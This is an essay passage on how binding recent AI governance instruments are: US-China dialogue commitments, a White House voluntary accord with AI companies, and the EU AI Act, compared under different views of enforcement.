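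When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. They announced this in separate texts, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November", while China called them the "AI Dialogue" and expected it "in November". Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses neither "treaty" nor "agreement" for the visit's results as a whole.

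By the lawyer's test, the arrangement is probably soft law. The two governments mostly promised to "exchange views", and neither text describes the promise as legally binding. The use of separate texts doesn't settle the question, because separate texts can form a treaty if the states intend them to.

The incident channel may not need to be hard law. If an AI system belonging to one country damages a hospital in the other, both governments benefit if they can quickly explain what happened. Neither gains much by refusing to answer, so the channel is close to a coordination problem, and penalties would add little. The two governments could still stop using the channel, though. Days after the visit, Trump said of cooperation with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

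The November understanding on military AI is more demanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's Asian trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Both reports rely on Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed.

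Even an oral understanding could be binding under international law. In 1933 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given about Greenland. But that assurance answered a definite request from Denmark, whereas the scope of the Shenzhen promise is unclear. Bessent spoke of "any" military decisions, while Udinmwen describes an agreement on "major" ones. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer switches on a system that then chooses targets for a week.

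A believer in practical necessity would trust this understanding less than the incident channel. Both sides would be tempted to remove the human from the decision if doing so made their weapons react faster, and neither could see inside the other's command systems to check. Making the promise a treaty would create legal responsibility but wouldn't solve either problem.

### The accord at the White House

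On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord on AI with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire independent auditors to test whether they work, and set up board committees to study the results. They also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

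Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it isn't legally enforceable. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the accord, but he didn't say what the committee could do if a company failed an audit.

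The accord falls outside soft international law because companies can't make agreements between states, and the International Law Commission has deliberately kept private entities out of its project. But the accord is a good test of how much a promise without legal force can achieve. Early criticism concerned what the companies had promised as much as whether anyone could enforce it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore fully comply by choosing modest controls and hiring an auditor to confirm that they worked. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

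The voluntary safety commitments that sixteen AI companies made to the Biden White House between 2023 and 2024 give some idea of what to expect from soft law. In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half the available points, and only 17% for protecting models from theft. These scores probably understate compliance, since a company may do more than it discloses. They still suggest that publicity alone didn't persuade most of the companies to show they were keeping their commitments.

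One advantage of a domestic promise over an international one is that a government has authority over the companies. Congress could turn the accord into a statute, and existing law might already cover some breaches. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, which led to a binding order in 2012, and in 2019 it secured a $5 billion penalty against the company for violating that order. No legislature can make a joint statement by A and B binding without their consent.

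Two weeks before the accord, Koh and Walton (2026) drew a different conclusion from the companies' own warnings. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, they propose that international lawyers respond with urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. Such efforts need not all be treaties with penalties. Koh's earlier work explains how international rules can become effective once legislatures and courts adopt them, and that process can start from soft law. But under the constitutive claim, legal efforts to regulate AI would produce international law only if they included enforcement. The Straits Times has reported a proposal from Singapore for a UN framework convention on AI safety, which would be binding but might at first contain few precise duties.

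### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a supranational body power over frontier AI. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a regulation rather than an international agreement, but the Union's power to adopt it comes from treaties between states.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European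 Union.

This is hard law on every dimension of the scale and would satisfy nearly every version of the constitutive claim. The Modern State Conception is harder to satisfy because the Commission has no police, so national authorities have to collect the money if a company refuses to pay.

The Union can also penalise its own members, which is closer to the problem of enforcing a treaty against B. In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend disputed rules on disciplining judges. Poland refused, so the Commission deducted the money from funds Poland was due to receive from the Union. This didn't require force because the Commission already held something Poland wanted. An AI agency that controlled a supply of chips might have similar power, but neither the United States nor China receives a large annual payment from any international body.

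The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that trains a model in secret and never sells it in Europe faces little risk of a penalty. European enforcement works because developers want European customers, so it may not restrain a government seeking a military advantage.

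### How the instruments compare

The same instrument can count as hard law, soft law or no law, depending on the view. The table's second column shows the result of the lawyer's test, and the remaining columns show what follows from each claim about enforcement.

| Instrument | Intended to be legally binding? | Enforcement is constitutive | Enforcement is necessary | Enforcement is contingent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
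| EU AI Act | Yes | Hard law | Should influence companies that need the European market | Creates legal duties, and fines strengthen them |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify it, once in force | Soft, because it has no penalties | States will keep it where it costs them little | Creates legal responsibility without penalties |
| Summit declarations | No | Not law | Will change little that governments wanted to do anyway | May shape later laws, but a breach has no legal consequences |
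| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Probably not | Not law | Can work, because both sides gain by using the channel | Can work without legal form |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Probably not | Not law | Unreliable if breaking it brings a military advantage | May influence military policy, but a breach would be hard to define |
| White House accord | No, and it is not between states | Not law | Depends on customers, investors and the threat of regulation | Could gain legal force through Congress or consumer law |

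The views disagree most about the Council of Europe's convention. Only the constitutive claim puts it in the same class as an informal agreement. Someone who thinks penalties are necessary can accept that it is valid law but expect little from it when compliance becomes burdensome.

The views differ much less about the US-China incident channel. It probably isn't law under any of them, but even someone who thinks enforcement is necessary in practice can expect the channel to work if both governments answer each other's calls. For a limit on training, where one state has more to gain by cheating, the same person would want to know what the other could detect and withhold before asking whether the document was a treaty.
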